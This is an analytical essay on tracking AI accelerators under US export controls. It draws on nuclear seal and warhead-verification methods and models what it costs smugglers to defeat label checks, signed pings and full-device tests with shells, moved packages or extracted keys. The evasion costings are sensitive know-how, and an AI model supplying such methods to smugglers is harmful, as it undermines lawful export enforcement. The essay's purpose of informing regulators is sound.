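Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) point out in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that international inspectors may not be allowed to touch the containers, so the facility's own staff fit and remove the seals while inspectors watch. Few seals are designed to prevent cheating by the person who installs them. Chip inspectors would face the same problem if owners insisted that only their own technicians handle the servers.

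### Erasing a secret instead of recording an alarm

Johnston and colleagues think conventional seals have a basic flaw, which is that they must store the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives. This gives the attacker time to hide the evidence or make a fresh copy of the seal. Their alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, starts with a secret that shows nobody has opened it, and opening the seal erases that secret. An attacker who builds a perfect copy of the hardware doesn't know what secret to put in it.

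One prototype, the Time Trap, cost less than $8 in parts. When someone opens the container, it displays the time and a code for that minute, and it erases all the later codes. Only the owner's headquarters knows which code belongs to which minute. An inspector who hasn't been told the code can learn it only by opening the container, so she can't pretend to have checked the seal. The team built more than 20 kinds of anti-evidence seal, but outsiders still need to attack even a design that is good on paper.

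An accelerator's device key could work the same way if tampering erased it, which is the idea behind the FlexHEG enclosure. On today's accelerators, opening the server doesn't affect the key.

The same team proposed a version for cargo in transit, called "Town Crier". Sensors send a short "All OK" signal at regular intervals and stop if they detect an intruder. Blocking the signal doesn't help an attacker, because a missing signal counts as an alarm. A ping-based check treats missing replies in much the same way, but accelerators also stop replying for innocent reasons, such as repairs.

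Seals would be most useful while accelerators travel from the factory to the data center, because nobody has a good reason to open the boxes on the way and pings can't reach the accelerators inside. Once the accelerators are running, technicians open servers for repairs, and every repair would need a new seal and a record. Monitoring the exits would be easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in a data center and install security cameras to make sure none leave.

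Radio tags would be a poor substitute for seals. Johnston's team started with no knowledge of radio tags and needed two weeks and less than $20 in parts to demonstrate five ways to defeat them. Johnston considers the tags fine for inventory, where nobody is trying to cheat.

### Testing whether nuclear fuel is real

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian reactors to weapons. Its inspectors count the fuel assemblies, which are bundles of long metal rods, and compare their serial numbers with the operator's records. A dummy assembly with the right serial number would pass these checks, so the inspectors also measure a sample of the assemblies.

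Used fuel is so radioactive that the water around it glows blue. Inspectors look down into the storage pool through a viewer that amplifies the glow, and a steel dummy produces almost none of its own. Fresh fuel barely radiates, so inspectors place a detector around the fuel assembly, expose the assembly to neutrons and count the extra neutrons released when uranium splits.

The IAEA distinguishes three kinds of falsified item, and each needs a more precise measurement than the one before:

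| IAEA term | What is missing | Rough equivalent for an accelerator | Check for the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross defect | All or most of the material | A non-working replica | Any signed reply |
| Partial defect | A substantial part, such as half the rods | An H100 with dead memory stacks | A timed memory task |
| Bias defect | A small fraction | An H100 running a few percent slow | None that is reliable over a network |

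The IAEA also has an instrument for detecting partial defects, which maps the radiation inside a fuel assembly and can reveal individual missing rods. Inspectors check for bias defects by sending samples to a laboratory. A chip regulator can ignore bias defects, because a smuggler gains almost nothing from a few percent of one accelerator.

The number of items to measure follows from how many would have to be missing to matter. If a site has *N* items and a cheater has replaced *d* of them with dummies, then to find at least one with probability *P*, inspectors need to measure about

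n = N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))

This version of the sampling formula assumes that inspectors never measure the same item twice. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need for a bomb, and two used assemblies from a common type of reactor contain about that much. In a pool of 500 assemblies, d is therefore 2, and inspectors would have to measure 342 of them for a 90% chance of finding a dummy. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, if the regulator is worried about losing 500, 46 checks give the same chance. The accelerator site needs fewer checks because each chip matters much less than a fuel assembly, so a loss large enough to worry the regulator involves many more items.

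Spent nuclear fuel is easier to track than accelerators in some ways. Fuel assemblies sit in the same pool for years, so an IAEA camera above the pool can show whether anybody has moved one between inspections. Accelerators change owners, go out for repair and move between data centers. A used assembly also glows whether or not the operator cooperates, whereas an owner can switch an accelerator off.

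### Telling a warhead from a hoax

If a treaty required countries to destroy warheads, a cheater could hand over a fake and keep the real one. Warhead designs are secret, so inspectors can't open the container to check and have to rely on radiation that passes through its walls. They can interpret this radiation in two main ways.

The template method compares the radiation from each item with a recording from a warhead known to be genuine. It can detect even a fake that contains plutonium, if the plutonium's shape or amount is wrong. Getting that first genuine warhead is difficult. One proposal is to let inspectors pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a country would be unlikely to keep fakes there.

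The attribute method does not require a genuine warhead for comparison. The two sides agree on properties that any warhead of this kind should have, such as weapons-grade plutonium above a minimum mass, and the equipment tests for each. The method's weakness is that anything with those properties passes, including a plain lump of plutonium of the right grade and mass.

In both cases the raw measurements could reveal secrets, so the equipment goes behind an "information barrier", which shows only a pass or a fail. The host has to trust that the barrier doesn't leak, and the inspectors have to trust that it doesn't always show a pass. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) built an information barrier together as part of joint research on verifying warhead dismantlement.

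The timed memory and arithmetic tasks are attribute tests. A B200 passes an H100's test, just as a lump of plutonium passes a warhead's, because each has the properties the test measures. A hardware fingerprint is a template, but for one particular chip. Regulators can get a genuine reference much more easily than warhead inspectors can, because the maker can record every accelerator's fingerprint before selling it.

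Secrecy is also a smaller problem for accelerators. The owner may want to protect the models and data in memory, but a regulator can learn an H100's memory size and speed from Nvidia's own publications. A signature already does the job of an information barrier, because it proves that the key is present without revealing it.

The biggest advantage accelerators have over warheads is that inspectors can send a chip a challenge it has never received before. A warhead's natural radiation is the same at every inspection, so a cheater who builds one good hoax can keep using it. A fake accelerator would have to respond correctly to a new challenge each time. If the owner says the accelerator is switched off or broken, inspectors can only examine it physically and must rely on a tag or laboratory tests.

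## When is substitution the cheapest way around chip tracking?

A smuggler who substitutes a chip has to pay for whatever he leaves at the declared site, so he will do it only if the alternatives cost more. He could ship the accelerator and let it miss its checks. His customer could instead buy a licensed model, rent accelerators in another country, or look for older ones that no registry lists.

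### The cost of one smuggled accelerator

For each working accelerator that reaches a buyer in China, the cost *C* is roughly

C = B + M + A + q × L

Here *B* is the purchase price, *M* is the smuggling premium, *A* is the cost of whatever answers tracking checks in the accelerator's place, *q* is the chance that tracking leads regulators to the smuggler, and *L* is what the smuggler loses if it does. The current premium already compensates smugglers for existing risks, such as customs searches and informants, so *q* covers only the extra risk that tracking adds.

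Alan Hao Hsu paid about $23,000 per chip for H100s and H200s. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the nonprofit C4ADS, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutions from July 2025 to January 2026. They were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The difference suggests a premium of around $7,000, or 30%.

That estimate is weak because the two groups of chips may be different models, and the universities bought theirs in multimillion-dollar contracts, where the price of a single chip is hard to isolate. Megaspeed's imports suggest a smaller premium. Kondi puts them at $4.6 billion for 2022 to 2025, and the company reportedly bought at least 136,000 GPUs, so it paid no more than about $34,000 each if the two figures cover the same purchases. Customs records don't give a reliable price either. According to Tom's Hardware's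 *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, some valuable shipments in the C4ADS data had no stated cost or weight, and others had suspiciously round values.

The premium is the same whether or not the smuggler leaves a stand-in, so an error in M changes only the comparison with licensed and rented chips. The loss L matters more. Civil fines under US export law can reach twice the value of the transaction, which would be $60,000 for a $30,000 chip. A smuggler can also lose future business. A front company that diverts the same number of chips every quarter and expects to continue for two more years has eight more premiums at stake, or up to $56,000 for each chip in the current batch.

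| Input | Value per accelerator | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, B | $23,000 | Hsu's purchases |
| Smuggling premium, M | $7,000 | Inferred from Kondi's average |
| Loss, L | $60,000 | Assumed, at twice the price in China |
| Shell with copied labels | $250 | Assumed, at $2,000 for a replica of an eight-accelerator server |
| Moving a package to another board | $4,000 | Assumed, at $2,000 for the work (within the range of Shenzhen repair prices) and $2,000 for a board |
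| Extracting a key from a die | $10,750 | Assumed, and very uncertain |
| Second working H100 | $23,000 | Same as the purchase price |

The price of extracting a key from an H100 isn't public, if anyone can do it at all. Suppose a laboratory spends a fixed sum *F* to develop a method, uses it on enough chips to get *n* successes, and a fraction *y* of the chips still work afterward. The cost per success is then

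A = F / n + B × (1 − y) / y

With F at $5 million, n at 1,000 and y at 80%, the cost per chip is $5,000 for the laboratory plus $5,750 for ruined chips, or $10,750 in total. A smuggler with only 100 chips would pay $50,000 per chip for the laboratory alone. If half the chips died, the total for the smuggler with 1,000 chips would rise to $28,000 per chip.

### A stand-in or silence

A diverted accelerator that simply goes silent needs no stand-in, so A is zero. Let *qₛ* be the chance that regulators catch the smuggler after silence, and *qₐ* the chance that they catch him despite a stand-in. The stand-in is cheaper only if

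A < (qₛ − qₐ) × L

A ping server records every missed reply, but someone at BIS must then investigate it, rule out a broken or warehoused chip, and find a seller who is still within reach. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would fully fix this.

Staying silent suits a smuggler who plans one large deal through a shell company and then closes the company. A company that wants to order again has more to lose. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly placed orders throughout 2024 and 2025. The seller's compliance staff had to be satisfied before more servers could ship, so the defendants had a reason to pay for replicas.

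### Labels, signed pings and a full-device test

The next table applies the inputs above to three kinds of check. All the detection probabilities are assumptions. The last column shows how many years a buyer would have to use the smuggled accelerator before it cost less than renting one at the illustrative $2 an hour.

| Check | What happens at the declared site | Stand-in | Chance of detection | Cost per usable chip | Years to beat renting |
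|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $0 | 0% | $30,000 | 2.4 |
| Labels only | The chip is missing | $0 | 20% | $42,000 | 3.2 |
| Labels only | A shell stays | $250 | 5% | $33,250 | 2.6 |
| Signed pings | The chip goes silent | $0 | 50% | $60,000 | 4.5 |
| Signed pings | The board's security chip still answers | $4,000 | 10% | $40,000 | 3.1 |
| Signed pings | Other hardware holds the extracted key | $10,750 | 10% | $46,750 | 3.6 |
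| Pings and full-device test | The chip goes silent | $0 | 50% | $60,000 | 4.5 |
| Pings and full-device test | A second H100 holds the extracted key | $33,750 | 10% | $69,750 | 5.1 |

If inspectors read only labels, a shell adds less than 1% to the price of a smuggled chip and removes most of the risk, so nearly every smuggler would use one. GPS tracking would also be cheap to defeat. According to IAPS, equipment that fakes a GPS position can cost as little as $200, and one set might serve a whole site.

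When pings are signed, the cost of a stand-in depends on where the signing key is stored. If the key is in a separate security chip, a stand-in costs about as much as a repair. If it is in the accelerator die, the smuggler needs a laboratory and will destroy some chips in the process. Substitution is cheaper when buyers fill in the registry themselves, because the smuggler can register a faulty accelerator that can still sign and never declare the working one. The faulty unit would cost about $6,000, assuming it sells for a quarter of the new price.

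Letting a chip go silent is cheaper than using these stand-ins only if regulators rarely follow up. With L at $60,000, silence is cheaper than the separate security chip if the smuggler's chance of detection is below 17%, and cheaper than the extracted key if it is below 28%. With a full-device test, silence is cheaper up to a 66% chance of detection.

The full-device test changes the choice more fundamentally, because a stand-in that can pass it is roughly the machine the buyer wants. If the stand-in is unregistered, the smuggler could send it to China for $30,000 and leave the registered chip alone, however high the penalty. If it is registered, a simultaneous test would expose the substitution. Substitution could still make sense if the stand-in passed the test but was less useful to the buyer, for example because it lacked the fast links that join accelerators for large training runs.

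### Penalties and the chance of detection

Regulators can change both q and L. The table shows the most a smuggler would pay for a stand-in, given his loss and how much the stand-in lowers his chance of detection.

| Loss if caught | Lower by 5 points | Lower by 20 points | Lower by 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $60,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| $200,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |

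A $250 shell is worth buying in every cell if the deception works. An extracted key, at $10,750, is worth buying only in the four cells with the largest amounts. The bottom row shows a drawback of heavier penalties, which make smuggling less attractive but also make better fakes worth buying. With a loss of $200,000 under signed pings, a silent chip would cost the smuggler $130,000, and a chip with an extracted key would cost $60,750.

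Catching more stand-ins works better. If random return requests raised the chance of detecting a stand-in from 10% to 30%, using the extracted key would cost $58,750 per usable chip, and its advantage over silence would shrink to $1,250. Regulators can raise the detection rate without changing the law on penalties, but they need inspectors and a laboratory.

These results also depend on who bears the loss. A fine of $60,000 per chip would do little to deter a smuggler who lives in China and will never travel to the US. His partners in Malaysia or California bear most of the risk, so they would presumably want a larger share of the premium.

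### Licensed chips and unregistered ones

According to Tom's Hardware, the US licenses sales of the H20, the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case, with a 25% tariff on the H200. If an H200 costs $23,000 before the tariff (an assumption based on Hsu's average), the licensed price is $28,750, which is less than the $30,000 estimate for a smuggled chip. The H200 does as much arithmetic as the H100 and has more memory. On price alone, then, a buyer with a license should have no reason to want a smuggled H100.

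But the buyer also needs permission from Beijing, which, to help Huawei and other domestic makers, discourages purchases of American AI chips. Beijing made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each received roughly 10,000. If the stockpile is that large, Beijing could immediately reduce demand for smuggled H100s by letting it in. The incentive to smuggle would remain for Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't license for China, and for smaller buyers without approval.

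Older and unregistered chips are the cheapest for a smuggler, at $30,000 on the assumptions above, because no tracking scheme requires them to respond. Their price will rise as they become scarcer. A smuggler would switch to registered chips with shells once the extra cost of an unregistered chip passed $3,250, and to registered chips with extracted keys once it passed $16,750.

That could take years, because chips exported before the Chip Security Act's requirement takes effect might have no tracking. The committee text that Rehman quotes does cover chips re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would apply to older chips when they are resold. But this relies on the seller declaring the sale, which an owner in Malaysia won't do if he is selling his 2024 H100s to a smuggler.

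Nvidia's new requirement for cloud companies outside the US could shorten the wait for signed pings. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), citing The Register, reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software signs each GPU's data, including power use and network delay, with a certificate built into the chip. Nvidia's own documents don't seem to go that far. If the report is correct, many accelerators already in Southeast Asia could come under something close to signed pings without waiting for Congress.

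### Renting

A rented accelerator costs $17,520 a year at $2 an hour if the customer keeps it all year. The price includes the server, the building and the electricity. A smuggled accelerator needs those too. The servers in the Georgia case cost about $5,000 more per accelerator than Hsu paid for chips alone, and running costs might be $3,000 a year (assumed). Over *t* years, smuggling and renting cost the same when

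t = (C + 5,000) / (17,520 − 3,000)

Renting costs more than buying an untracked chip only after 2.4 years. Renting accelerators for a three-month training run would cost $4,380 per chip, so smuggling chips to train a single large model makes no financial sense if renting is available. This calculation leaves out repairs, which favor renting, and the chip's resale value, which favors owning.

Some buyers will smuggle accelerators even when it costs more than renting them. Renting leaves records with a foreign company, which can cut the customer off. Most of the institutions in Kondi's purchasing records have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry, and they may not want to send their work to a data center in Johor. A company that runs a popular AI service around the clock for years also has a financial reason to smuggle.

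### What tracking costs the regulator

CSET concludes that regulators could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Tavenner reports that CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling the cost of pings and physical inspections and how many diverted chips each would be expected to find. In no scenario did inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET also expects the advantage of pings to grow as more chips are deployed, because pinging another thousand accelerators from a server costs almost nothing, unlike inspecting them.

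A result that holds in every scenario doesn't depend much on any single guess about costs. But chips found per dollar measures leads, and pings do best on it when diverted chips stop answering. If smugglers left stand-ins with the right keys, pings would find none of those chips, while an inspector might notice an accelerator that can't do any work. CSET recommends pings as the main method and inspections to follow up leads. Avellar and Grunewald suggest much the same order. They think on-site visits are best for high-risk exports, because visits take so much labor. Video inspections are cheaper, but they warn that an owner could fake one with AI-generated footage.

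In 2024, IAPS estimated a much lower cost of less than $1 million to set up a software-only ping system and maintain it for several years, or about a dollar per chip for a million accelerators. Transformer describes the same research as an estimate for rolling out a firmware update, which is a smaller job. Either way, $1 million is unlikely to cover everything CSET recommends, including an independent operator for the servers and one body that tracks every chip through its resales. Investigating the leads could cost far more than the pings. Transformer also quotes an industry letter saying that tracking could "come at too great a cost", a phrase that may also refer to customers' trust in American chips.

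On IAPS's figure, a ping system would easily pay for itself. If it raised the cost of a smuggled chip from $30,000 to even $40,000, as with the separate security chip, smuggling 1,000 chips would cost an extra $10 million. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a check can be useful even if it isn't fully secure, because an early warning helps BIS investigate sooner and makes smugglers more likely to be caught. Tavenner's interview is more cautious. The added costs could deter some smuggling, but nobody can know how much.

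### Does tracking only push buyers into renting?

If tracking adds $10,000 to the cost of a smuggled chip, some buyers will rent instead, and China will have the same computing power as before. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply 40% of China's AI computing power. If that total includes rented chips, and smuggled chips make up a third of the rest, as in Epoch AI's median estimate, then smuggling supplies about 20% of the total, half as much as renting.

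Renting was popular partly because it seemed legal. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule didn't specify whether it covered a Chinese company that only rented time on the chips. Southeast Asian countries soon became among the largest importers of AI chips.

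On November 15, 2026, BIS (2026) announced a remote access rule meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the export controls. It took effect on November 19. Under a new section of the export regulations, a supplier needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.

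A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives 750, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that the limit was about 800 H100s or 200 of the most advanced Blackwells. DePue's estimate for training Kimi K3 was 4,500 Blackwells, more than 20 times the limit.

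Splitting a rental between two sites that share work won't help, because BIS counts linked data centers together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated providers. That would be awkward for training one large model, which needs its accelerators close together, but easier for running a finished model for many users.

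The rule also covers chips exported earlier. A data center that starts renting above the limit needs a license, and existing providers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must ask who a data center's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The five countries that now need licenses for the chips themselves are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), buyers headquartered in the US are excluded if the exporter reports the transaction.

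The rule weakens the displacement objection but doesn't remove it. McGuire points out that it doesn't apply inside the US, so Chinese companies could move their rentals from Johor to Northern Virginia. He expects smugglers to move too, from Malaysia to countries such as Bhutan or Nepal, which can still receive chips without a license. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such sales.

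Even where the rule doesn't reach, if tracking moves a buyer from smuggled chips to rented ones, the US gains some control over computing power that it would otherwise have lost, provided it's willing to use that control. A company that rents from an American or Malaysian provider depends on that provider every month, and the US can order the provider to stop, whereas nobody can take back an accelerator that has reached Shanghai.

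Each of the two policies also depends on records the other produces. BIS can't judge whether a data center has exceeded 12 million TPP without knowing roughly which chips are there, which it could learn from a registry with signed replies. Customer records from the remote access rule would show whether anyone is paying for those chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would help with both.

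Closing the rental route makes smuggling more attractive again. Suppose the rule doubled the price of hidden renting to $4 an hour because customers had to work through front companies. A smuggled chip with an extracted key would then become cheaper than renting after 1.6 years instead of 3.6, and a silent one after 2.0 years instead of 4.5. Buyers who gave up on smuggling because renting was easier would have a reason to return to it. There would then be more diverted chips that pings could find, though pings seemed pointless while those buyers could rent freely.
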